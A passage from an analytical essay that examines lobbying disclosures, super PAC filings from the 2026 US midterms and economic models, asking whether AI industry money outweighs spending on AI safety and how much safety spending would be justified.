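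The quarterly report names the client, the lobbyists, and the houses of Congress and agencies they contacted. It also lists the issues under broad codes such as "Taxes" or "Trade". There is no code for AI, so lobbyists mention it in a free-text field under another code. Suppose a company reports spending $1 million and lists tariffs, child safety, data-centre permits and tests of AI models. The report would look the same whether the company spent $20,000 or $700,000 on lobbying about the tests.

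The totals seem fairly reliable. GAO estimates that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94% of reports, and about 2% of those were off by $10,000 or more. But GAO checks a sample of filed reports, and isn't required to look for organizations that failed to register.

Lobbying disclosures also leave out some paid advice. TurbineOne, an AI defence company, pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners to help with its messaging, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so no lobbying report shows the fees.

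### Where the advocates' figures come from

The Counterfactual argues that the AI industry is winning in Washington, citing figures for 2025: the industry spent $105 million on lobbying, one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI, Nvidia spent $4.97 million, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund spent $310,000.

The $105 million covers a few large companies' federal lobbying on every subject, though The Counterfactual's phrase "the AI industry" makes it sound like money for AI policy. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) attributes the figure to "11 Big Tech companies" and links to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026). That article compares the companies in a chart but doesn't state a total in its text, so the $105 million is probably the sum of the chart.

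| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Latest quarterly figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $5.99 million (April–June) |
| Amazon | $17.89 million | no figure |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.10 million | $3.57 million (April–June) |
| Microsoft | $9.36 million | $2.69 million (April–June) |
| Nvidia | $4.97 million | $2.15 million (July–September) |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $2.11 million (July–September) |
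| OpenAI | nearly $3 million | $1.53 million (July–September) |

Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, the four largest spenders, spent a combined $66.6 million on lobbying in 2025, or 63% of the $105 million. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $6 million, or 6%. The figures for the first four companies come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and those for OpenAI and Anthropic come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

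The biggest companies lobby on much more than AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy, copyright and European technology rules among their other subjects. But a list of 11 large companies leaves out many smaller ones that work almost entirely on AI. Truthout's *Once a niche topic in federal lobbying AI is now a major* reports that Scale AI spent $1.2 million and Shield AI $1.4 million, and Shield AI's filings refer to autonomous military systems. Bloomberg's headline total for big technology companies was slightly higher, at $109 million (*Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump*, 2026).

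Bloomberg Government also tried to isolate lobbying on AI. It searched the reports for terms such as "machine learning", "GPU" and "self-driving", then added up what lobbying firms earned according to the matching reports. The total for 2025 was almost $130 million. This total has the same weakness as the $105 million, because a report that mentions AI once among ten subjects contributes its full amount. It also leaves out companies' in-house lobbying but includes spending by opponents of the AI industry. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid lobbyists over $1 million.

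The one-in-four figure comes from the consumer group Public Citizen. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched House records for mentions of AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. They found that 3,570 of 13,699 federal lobbyists (26%) had reported at least one of these subjects in 2025. About 90% of those lobbyists, or 23% of all federal lobbyists, had mentioned AI specifically.

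The figure is accurate, but it includes a lobbyist who raised AI once while working mainly on hospital payments. Most of these lobbyists don't work for AI developers. Software and services companies accounted for only 30% of them. The organizations with the most AI lobbyists include the US Chamber of Commerce, with 91, and the tax software company Intuit, with 51. The search probably missed other lobbyists, since a company that lobbies for data centres can describe the subject as "energy infrastructure".

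Nvidia's figure is easier to check. According to a shareholder resolution published by the investor coalition ICCR, Nvidia spent $3.46 million on federal lobbying in the first three quarters of 2025. Quiver Quantitative, which tracks new filings, lists $1.44 million for the fourth quarter in one notice and $1.46 million in another, possibly because Nvidia corrected its report. The total for the year is therefore $4.90 million or $4.92 million, within about 1% of The Counterfactual's figure. Nvidia spent $640,000 in 2024, so its lobbying spending grew almost eightfold.

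Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives a higher figure for Nvidia, $6 million in 2025. A likely explanation is double counting, since a company's report should include what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same fees as income. Bloomberg Government's comparison with the recording industry suggests that Nvidia paid outside firms roughly $1 million, which is about the difference between the two figures.

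The Counterfactual says that after this spending, the Trump administration weakened controls on chip exports, and the GAIN AI Act, a bill to restrict those exports, failed. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips abroad, so its lobbying may have contributed to these outcomes. But the administration also had its own reasons to support American chip companies, and the order of events doesn't show how much the lobbying mattered.

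The Counterfactual gives only an annual total for the CAIS Action Fund, $310,000. The primary source would be the group's own four reports to Congress for 2025. A small total is plausible for a safety group. The Center for AI Policy, which had three lobbyists, reported $74,165 for the second quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, a service that summarizes lobbying reports.

### Reports for 2026 and the EU register

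AI developers have increased their lobbying spending much faster than the biggest technology companies have. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). By the end of September, Anthropic had spent at least $5.6 million, 80% more than in all of 2025. Meta's second-quarter spending was slightly below its quarterly average for 2025.

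Infobae also reports that the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted $7.5 million for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter, while the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain the gap between the two totals. Fees counted twice could explain it.

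The companies' disclosures cover a wide range of issues. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* lists safety oversight, cybersecurity tests of advanced models and copyright for OpenAI, and 6G networks, quantum computing and export controls for Nvidia. Anthropic lobbied on chip exports, children's online safety and who should pay for data centres' electricity. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a bill doesn't show whether the company supports it, and that the amount spent doesn't show that the company got what it wanted.

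Technology companies also report to the European Union's Transparency Register, giving an annual estimate, usually a range, of what they spend on all their efforts to influence EU policy. The register counts public campaigns and commissioned research, so a company could run the same campaign in Brussels and Washington and report more for Brussels. It doesn't divide the money by subject either. Meta's budget covers privacy, competition and online content as well as AI, so adding it to Meta's American total would worsen the problem with the $105 million figure.

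### What to compare with $105 million

The $105 million spent on lobbying in 2025 is close to McAleese's narrow count of safety funding for 2024, $111 million. It is also about 340 times the $310,000 that the CAIS Action Fund spent on lobbying. Someone could use the first comparison to argue that the two sides are evenly matched, and the second to argue that safety advocates are barely represented.

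The first comparison helps in judging claims that the safety field is huge and well funded, because it shows that 11 companies spent about as much on lobbying alone. But both figures should come from the same year. In 2025, safety funding on the narrow count was about $510 million, nearly five times what the companies spent on lobbying. Neither comparison shows who has more influence over lawmakers.

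The second comparison is better for that question, since both sums paid for lobbying. But its ratio of 340 to 1 depends heavily on who is included on each side. Counting only OpenAI and Anthropic on the industry side reduces it to about 20 to 1. Adding the one known quarter of the Center for AI Policy's spending to the safety side instead reduces it to about 270 to 1.

Open Philanthropy Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to Coefficient Giving, may also be spending money on AI safety lobbying. Legis1 found two reports for the second quarter of 2026, each showing that the fund paid $110,000 to the same lobbying firm. If these were separate payments, the fund spent $220,000 in three months, over two-thirds of the CAIS Action Fund's total for 2025. However, neither report lists a subject, and Coefficient Giving also funds causes other than AI.

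Anthropic is harder to classify. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company lobbied members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, which annoyed White House officials. So it isn't quite right that all the money is on the side of no regulation and no accountability, as Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Infobae.

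If Anthropic is one of the 11 companies, counting its $3.1 million as safety lobbying instead cuts the ratio from 340 to 1 to about 30 to 1. That overstates safety lobbying, because Anthropic also lobbies on military purchasing and AI in health care, where it has products to sell. Still, the choice of where to count this one company changes the ratio more than the entire budget of the best-known safety group does.

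A fair ratio would compare what companies spend opposing AI safety rules with what everyone spends supporting them. The disclosure reports don't give enough detail to calculate it, because they don't divide spending by subject or show whether it went to supporting or opposing a rule. The industry probably has a large advantage, since even the narrowest comparison gives 20 to 1, but too little is known to justify a figure as precise as 340 to 1.

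### Counting lobbyists instead

Some advocates compare the number of lobbyists instead of the money. But outside lobbyists serve many clients, so one of them shouldn't count the same as a full-time advocate. If five lobbyists each spend one day a month working for an AI company, its report lists five people who together do about a quarter of one full-time job. Firms also sometimes list anyone who helps with a client, even people who do too little lobbying to have to register.

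The same lobbyists can also work for both sides. In 2024, several people at one firm reportedly represented both OpenAI and the CAIS Action Fund. A company's own policy staff may also spend most of their time on antitrust or privacy, so the two sides could be more evenly matched on advanced AI than in total lobbying spending.

A larger lobbying team can follow more legislation. A company with dozens of lobbyists is unlikely to miss a bill that affects it, even if none of them works on AI full-time, while a group with three could easily miss a committee's change to an important sentence because all three are busy elsewhere.

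Tanglis and O'Grady also counted pairings of lobbyists with clients they represented on AI issues, so a lobbyist with five such clients counts five times. They found 6,110 pairings in 2025, which Moore mistakenly describes as 6,110 lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other clients for 1,094. The ratio is less than 5 to 1, far below any of the ratios in dollars. However, few of the 1,094 pairings would have involved work on severe risks, because the category includes every university seeking research money.

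### Why safety grants can't simply become lobbying

Most safety grants go to 501(c)(3) charities, which pay no income tax and whose donors can deduct their gifts. In return, lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of their work, and they can't support or oppose political candidates.

Because "substantial" is vague, many charities choose a fixed limit instead. They can spend 20% of their first $500,000 of annual spending on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of anything above that, up to $1 million a year. If the fictional Harbour Institute spent its full $10 million in a year, its limit would be:

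$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + (5% × $8.5 million) = $650,000

Only a quarter of that $650,000, or $162,500, could pay for urging the public to contact lawmakers. The tax rules define lobbying as trying to influence legislation, so balanced research on a policy usually doesn't count, and neither does advising an agency on its regulations.

The rules for private foundations are stricter. A foundation can't earmark a grant for lobbying, but it can give a charity general support and let the charity decide whether to lobby within its own limit.

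A 501(c)(4) group has no such limit on lobbying, and it can do some election work as long as that isn't its main purpose. But donors can't deduct their gifts to it, so a charity with a separate action fund, such as the Center for AI Safety, has to find donors for the fund who are willing to give without the deduction.

The AI safety field seems to lobby less than the limits on charities allow. If the $510 million of safety funding in 2025 had gone to 51 charities that each spent $10 million, they could legally have spent $33 million on lobbying, more than 100 times the Action Fund's total. The law therefore only partly explains why so little safety money appears in lobbying reports. Many funders choose to pay for research or training, and many recipients don't want to lobby.

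### Fellows, think tanks and trade associations

Much of what safety donors spend on policy doesn't appear in lobbying reports. In late 2023, Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that Open Philanthropy had put hundreds of millions of dollars into think tanks and into programmes that place staff in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy funded AI and biosecurity staff in all three Senate offices that majority leader Chuck Schumer had chosen to help investigate AI.

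The think tank RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy for AI and biosecurity that year. It then played an important part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Politico. The grants were about 48 times what the CAIS Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025, but they would not appear in a comparison of lobbying reports. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico that the money for AI policy fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided" in favour of safety advocates.

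Some critics in the article said that the fellows drew attention to human extinction and away from bias, privacy and copyright. Representative Ted Lieu supported this complaint when he said that tech-funded groups rarely asked him for laws against existing harms. Other critics suspected that donors with ties to AI companies wanted strict rules to keep out smaller competitors. This complaint is weaker, because the same donors also fund work on restricting the leading companies, and a rule can favour big companies without that being its purpose.

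Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that concern about catastrophic risks didn't mean dismissing other research. He said people had called his organization's pandemic work speculative before COVID, and that outside experts now took the AI risks seriously. Samuel Hammond, an economist sympathetic to the movement, said its members believed what they said about AI and had simply started thinking about it early.

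Sincerity doesn't settle whether donors should pay for people who advise lawmakers. A fellow brings knowledge that a busy office might otherwise lack, but the donor influences which fellows are available and what they know about. This differs from lobbying because the fellow works for the lawmaker and doesn't report to a client. The influence can also be short-lived. Despite the money spent on the policy network, the Trump administration has since replaced many of Biden's AI orders with its own.

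Companies also influence policy through trade associations. TechNet, which represents technology executives, lists avoiding a patchwork of state AI laws as its top priority for 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, whose lobbyists contacted the White House in 2025. So Anthropic can oppose one limit on state AI laws while its membership fees support lobbying for data centres. Trade associations file their own lobbying reports, but these don't show how much each member paid, and adding them to the companies' totals could count the same money twice.

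In its shareholder resolution, ICCR objects that Nvidia names four trade associations it supports but doesn't disclose how much of its payments to them goes to lobbying. ICCR also wants to know what the company gives to 501(c)(4) groups. State lobbying reports can also be incomplete. The resolution cites an analysis of one company's reports in 48 states, which gave no amounts in 25 of them.

Companies can also fund research at think tanks and universities, and American lobbying reports have no line for such grants. Other payments buy goodwill more directly. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says the AI industry was among the donors that gave millions of dollars to President Trump after his election in 2024, and technology executives have since helped pay for his rebuilding of the White House's East Wing.

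## Election filings: the 2026 US midterms

Election filings are more detailed than lobbying reports because they give the candidate, date and cost of each batch of advertising, which shows whom the money was meant to help. AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on federal races by 6 November 2026, three days after the midterm elections, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved. Groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million of this and the industry's side spent $27.9 million, so the filings don't support the claim that AI safety advocates are outspent in politics. However, the industry figure is probably about $9 million too low, and the safety side's lead depends on counting the groups Anthropic backs as safety groups.

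### Pledged, raised, spent and left over

Super PACs influence elections mainly through independent expenditures. This is money spent on advertisements, leaflets and text messages for or against a candidate, without coordinating with any campaign. Super PACs usually have to report this spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) within a day or two, but they name their donors only in periodic reports.

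Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who favour data centres, began advertising in mid-October. It spent $2.51 million on one Senate candidate, according to *Building the Future* (2026), part of an election tracker by Transformer, a publication on AI politics. The super PAC's last donor report before the advertisements covered only the period up to 30 September and showed that it had raised nothing.

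Committees also transfer money to each other before spending it. Leading the Future passes its donations to Think Big, which supports and attacks Democrats, and to American Mission, which supports Republicans. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) reports that by 14 October Leading the Future had received $75.98 million and paid out $52.16 million, but $47 million of that went to other committees, and it had bought no candidate advertising itself. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows that Think Big had raised $25.03 million by the same date, $24.5 million of it from Leading the Future. Adding the two committees' receipts counts that $24.5 million twice, giving a total of $101 million when outside donors had supplied only about $76.5 million.

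Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from a project that tracks political money, seems to count $5 million twice. Its $80.8 million total for the network's fundraising includes $5 million that Think Big got from Leading the Future. The site's earlier total of $75.8 million, in *Networks*, looks right.

| Leading the Future and its affiliates | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Announced at launch | $100 million | August 2025 |
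| Planned spending | up to $125 million | February 2026 |
| Announced as raised | over $140 million | April 2026 |
| Raised, according to FEC filings | about $77 million | 14 October 2026 |
| Spent for or against candidates | $37.3 million | 22 November 2026 |
| Left over | more than $20 million | after the election |

Announcements are a poor guide to spending in other cases too. In March 2026, a group called Innovation Council Action claimed to have $100 million to promote President Trump's AI agenda. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record of it spending anything.

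Meta set up its own committees for state elections. It announced $45 million for one, the American Technology Excellence Project, and $20 million for another in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). By 22 June both were dormant, and Meta had spent $1.9 million through two smaller committees in Texas and Illinois, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker that includes some state filings. That is 3% of the $65 million it had announced, though most of the autumn campaign was still to come.

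### Did Leading the Future raise $125 million in 2025?

The super PAC raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to the Washington news site NOTUS, which cites the group's own filing. Almost all of it came from four gifts of $12.5 million each, from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife Anna. An AFP report from February 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026), gives a figure of $125 million and attributes it to "official filings" for the second half of 2025.

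The $125 million probably includes money that was promised but not yet paid. Fortune (2025) described Leading the Future as a $100 million network at its launch, before most of the money had arrived. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans eventually paid $75 million, and Greg Brockman planned to give another $25 million. Together these make $100 million, so the launch figure may have been the total these donors had promised. The remaining $25 million of the $125 million could have been for Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) group.

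The same explanation could apply to the $140 million in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Leading the Future announced that total for itself and its affiliates in April, when its own filing showed $75.54 million. The other $64 million could be in undisclosed accounts or include money donors hadn't yet paid. In late September, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* still described the super PAC as having $125 million in funding, about $49 million more than it had reported receiving.

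### From launch to election day

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in the 2024 elections, partly to punish candidates who favoured regulating that industry. Public First formed a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Public First's network has one super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and another for Republicans, Defending Our Values.

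On 11 February 2026, Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future their second $25 million. The next day, Anthropic announced $20 million for Public First Action, an opposing 501(c)(4) group. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) and the AFP report both mistakenly call the group a super PAC. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, bringing its total to $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated its money couldn't be used on elections, so none of the $40 million should appear in a total of election spending.

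The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his Democratic primary, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Think Big spent about $8.2 million of this opposing him, and the remaining $13 million or so was spent supporting him. He lost the primary on 23 June.

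After that, Leading the Future became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, mostly for safe seats, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Observers told Sledge that the AI super PACs had realized how unpopular AI had become.

Leading the Future was also losing donors. It reported no new donations for the third quarter, and Greg Brockman withdrew his planned second $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. Hashim and Irwin add that the investor Ron Conway, who had given Think Big $500,000, regretted it, according to a member of his staff. (Brockman had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, in September 2025. He did pay that money, as Schouten (2026) reports in *Trump’s super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*, and it is separate from his gifts to Leading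 the Future.)

New groups joined the other side. Guardrails Alliance, which draws on AI workers and teachers' unions, had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, according to Curi. Tomorrow Together, led by Democratic campaign staff, announced $4 million of spending that month.

### Who spent more?

Gage's figures come from Transformer's tracker as of 6 November. The $27.9 million for the industry can't be complete, because Hashim and Irwin had already put the spending of Leading the Future's network at $28.4 million three weeks earlier. Citation Needed counts $37.3 million by 22 November: $18.5 million from Think Big, $16.3 million from American Mission and $2.5 million from Building the Future. Transformer's pages for Think Big and Building the Future, updated on 1 December, match Citation Needed's figures for those two groups to within about $300,000, so the tracker's earlier total probably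 left out much of American Mission's spending.

Using Citation Needed's figure raises the total from $72.3 million to $81.7 million. The safety and populist groups still outspend the industry, but by 19% instead of 59%. Their $44.4 million could also be incomplete. The industry's total could be too, since the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future spent another $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates.

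| Date | Industry side | Safety and populist side | Who had spent more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | $8.2 million | $3.6 million | industry, 2.3 to 1 |
| 22 June | $26.3 million | $18.9 million | industry, 1.4 to 1 |
| November | $37.3 million | $44.4 million | safety and populist, 1.2 to 1 |

The April figures are from Transformer (2026), and the June figures cover only the Leading the Future and Public First networks. The industry was outspending safety advocates two to one in spring, but that ratio no longer held by November.

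None of these totals includes Meta's state-level spending. Transformer's *About This Tracker* states that its data comes only from the FEC, which covers federal elections. Meta had spent $1.9 million by June, which would hardly change the comparison, but the $65 million it announced would have reversed it. Leading the Future endorsed 16 state legislators in May and planned to support them with "awareness campaigns" by Build American AI, whose cost it didn't have to disclose.

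The post-election reports due on 3 December extend the record of donations and balances to 23 November. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026), published as the reports came in, covers the largest Republican donors but gives no new totals for the AI super PACs, so any estimate of what Leading the Future had left has to start from earlier balances. Its network reported $34 million in cash before the election, and its recorded spending grew by $8.9 million between mid-October and 22 November. Subtracting that spending from the cash leaves about $25 million, which fits Gage's "more than $20M".

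Even the corrected total of $81.7 million is small for an American election. It is about a sixth of what Elon Musk alone gave to candidates and committees.

### Is Anthropic part of the industry?

Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter rules on political money, says the AI industry gave over $180 million to super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups before the midterms. This is more than twice the corrected spending total, even though it is supposed to cover only the industry side. Part of the difference is that Campaign Legal Center counts donations, including unspent money. The rest is that it counts Anthropic as industry, while Transformer labels the Public First network "pro-safety".

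Four sums reported elsewhere add up to $180 million: $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million from the Brockmans, $40 million from Anthropic and $65 million announced by Meta. Campaign Legal Center may have reached its total differently. If it did use these sums, more than half the money came from Meta, whose two main committees were dormant in June, and Anthropic, which had barred its gifts from use in elections.

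Counting Public First as part of the industry also changes which side has spent more. Its super PACs had spent $20.8 million by July, according to Citation Needed. Moving that amount to the industry side brings the industry's spending to $58.1 million and everyone else's to $23.6 million.

| How the groups are classified | Industry side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's labels, with its figures for 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
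| The same labels, with Citation Needed's figure for the industry | $37.3 million | $44.4 million |
| Public First counted as industry | at least $58.1 million | at most $23.6 million |
| Populist groups left out | $37.3 million | roughly $29–38 million |

The last row matters because "pro-safety" covers groups with different aims. Gage separates Public First, which worries that advanced AI could be catastrophic, from Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which she calls AI populists. She says the populists object to who controls AI, not to the technology itself, and want to make the industry's money a liability for politicians. Tomorrow Together's $4 million and the more than $2 million that Guardrails Alliance spent on two races come to at least $6 million. If Guardrails Alliance spent everything it had raised by October, the populists' total was nearly $16 million. Excluding the populists,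 the pro-safety side spent about as much as the industry or less.

The candidates don't split clearly between the two networks either. American Mission and Defending Our Values, which belong to opposing networks, both paid for advertising supporting Kevin Hern, who was running for the Senate in Oklahoma. Leading the Future spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

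The claim that safety advocates are outspent is about support for regulation, so it is better to classify groups by the rules they support than by who funds them. On that basis, Public First belongs on the safety side. The populists are harder to place, because they may support the same bill as Public First without caring much about catastrophic risk. Counting Anthropic as industry still makes sense for someone worried about companies buying influence over their own regulation. Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic of backing policies that would help its own business.

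It is also unclear whether donations to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, should count as AI money. Brockman gave it $25 million, and Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $2.5 million late in the campaign. Trump has tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules, as industry leaders wanted, but the super PAC supports him on everything else as well. Including the $30 million would nearly double the industry's spending total.

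### Donors without names

Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of September, half of it from Anthropic and half from donors it doesn't have to name. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million of the unnamed donors' money to super PACs by spring. That money couldn't have come from Anthropic, which had barred its gift from being used in federal elections.

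A super PAC that receives money this way names only Public First Action as its donor, so it is impossible to tell how much of the safety side's money comes from AI company employees, wealthy people outside the industry or other advocacy groups. If some of it came from a group that also appears in a tally of safety funding, the same money could be counted in both totals.

Anthropic's restriction may also matter less than it seems. Suppose a group needs $20 million for staff and education campaigns and $20 million for elections. If one donor pays for all the staff and education campaigns, the group can spend everyone else's money on elections. That donor's gift makes the election spending possible even though none of it reaches a super PAC.

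Leading the Future was more open about its donors than its opponent, having named everyone who gave to its super PACs. Transformer found this ironic, because Public First Action wants AI companies to be more transparent. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 directly to a Public First super PAC, replied that using a 501(c)(4) group in this way "seems pretty standard". Transformer agreed that it was common, and acknowledged that secrecy about AI models might be far more dangerous than secrecy about donors.

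Leading the Future is less open about where its money goes. In a complaint to the FEC, Campaign Legal Center accuses Think Big and American Mission of sending over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence, according to Birnbaum (2026). Their filings show how much they spent on each candidate, but not who finally received the money.

Reporting delays also cause confusion. In Citation Needed's July figures, Public First's super PACs had raised $9.2 million and spent $20.8 million, probably because the site had their spending up to July but their donations only up to an earlier date. Much of that spending was on Bores, and New Yorkers voted in his primary before the super PACs had to report where the money came from.

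### The results in November

Leading the Future's network lost all three competitive general election races that Gage lists for it: Darline Graham's Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina. It spent more on Graham than on any other candidate, $5.2 million by Citation Needed's count. Dozens of other candidates it backed won, but mostly in safe seats.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But of the nine candidates Gage names as supported by Public First's network, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. If the network's money had decided these races, its Republicans should have done about as well as its Democrats. The simpler explanation is that 2026 was a very good year for Democrats,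 who gained at least 45 seats in the House and nine in the Senate. In one Florida district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat and Public First supported the Republican, and the Democrat won.

The populists' record looks better. Gage reports that all 11 candidates they opposed lost, though this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans. If each of the nine had an 80% chance of losing anyway, there would be about a 13% chance that all nine lost. The chance would be higher in practice because a national swing affects every race at once.

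The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future had endorsed. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against him, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. His defeat is the best evidence that the populists' money had an effect, because a national swing to the Democrats doesn't explain it. But it is only one race, and he may have lost for local reasons.

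Political groups often choose candidates who are likely to win, so a high success rate may show only that they are good at predicting elections. On 19 May, all five primary candidates supported by one of the AI networks won, which made AI money look very effective, but one of them, an incumbent in Oregon, got 78% of the vote and hardly needed the help.

Many of the advertisements weren't about AI either. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's network ran one advertisement saying that a Utah Democrat had "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Even if both candidates had won because of these advertisements, their wins wouldn't show what voters thought of AI regulation.

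In an exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. That hostility may have hurt candidates with links to the industry whether or not anyone advertised against them. To separate its effect from that of the spending, researchers would have to compare similar candidates in similar districts, with and without AI money in their races.

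Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the big technology companies, thinks Leading the Future wanted to scare lawmakers away from regulating AI at all. If that was its main purpose, rather than winning races, a better test of its success is how members of Congress behave once they know that a super PAC might spend $8 million against them. The Bores race suggests that such intimidation can fail even when the target loses. Bores said the spending had helped "elevate the issue of AI", and Micah Lasher, who beat him, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

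## How much would be enough, and could it be spent well

Economists usually decide how much to spend on safety by comparing the value of reducing a risk with the cost of doing so. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) does this for AI.

### What a smaller risk is worth

The earlier figure of $100,000 for sparing someone a 1% risk of death comes from the $10 million value of a statistical life that US government agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. That is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000), but it protects people for the rest of their lives, so they could spread the payment over the years before the danger arrives. Over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP per person.

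That is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. The right amount to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. Jones's simplest formula is:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income that people spend on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones takes 0.01 as a low guess. The risk is 1%, and a life is worth about 180 years of average consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). So s is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

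The full model replaces the guess about effectiveness with a formula for the risk that remains:

remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ + φδe^(−ax), where a = −T × ln(1 − ξ)

- δ is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything (1% in the baseline).
- φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove (a half).
- ξ is the share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate (a half).
- T is the number of years before the danger arrives (ten).
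- x is the share of GDP that goes to safety each year.

Jones then finds the value of x that is best for a selfish person, who weighs lower consumption now against a better chance of staying alive. In the baseline, that value is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the best value changes when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
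|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money could remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

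The amount worth spending falls when spending is less effective than in the baseline, because it buys too little safety. It also falls when spending is more effective, because a smaller amount buys most of the available safety.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values for the assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it.

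Summaries of the paper disagree because they quote different results from it. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* gives a range of 1–8% of GDP, where 1% is the level that most simulations exceed and 8% is their average. The baseline result is about 16%. The often repeated 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, or about 200 times the narrow count of safety funding for 2026.

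### A problem with the ten years

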